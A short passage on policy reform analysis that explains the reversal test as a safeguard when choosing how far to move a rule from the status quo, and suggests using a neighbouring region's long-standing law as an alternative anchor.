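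One safeguard is to apply the reversal test to the width, by asking whether the same planner would recommend going back to zero if the rule at 0.8 were already in force. In the example it would not, because a reform of 0.8 is better than none whichever value $k$ has.

The anchor can also be a law from another place. The main reason to stay near the current law is that there is good data about how people live under it. If a neighboring region has had a better rule for many years, that rule may be equally well observed, and a country with a harmful status quo could start from it. The analyst would then need to check that people in the two places respond in similar ways, and to allow for the cost of the change.
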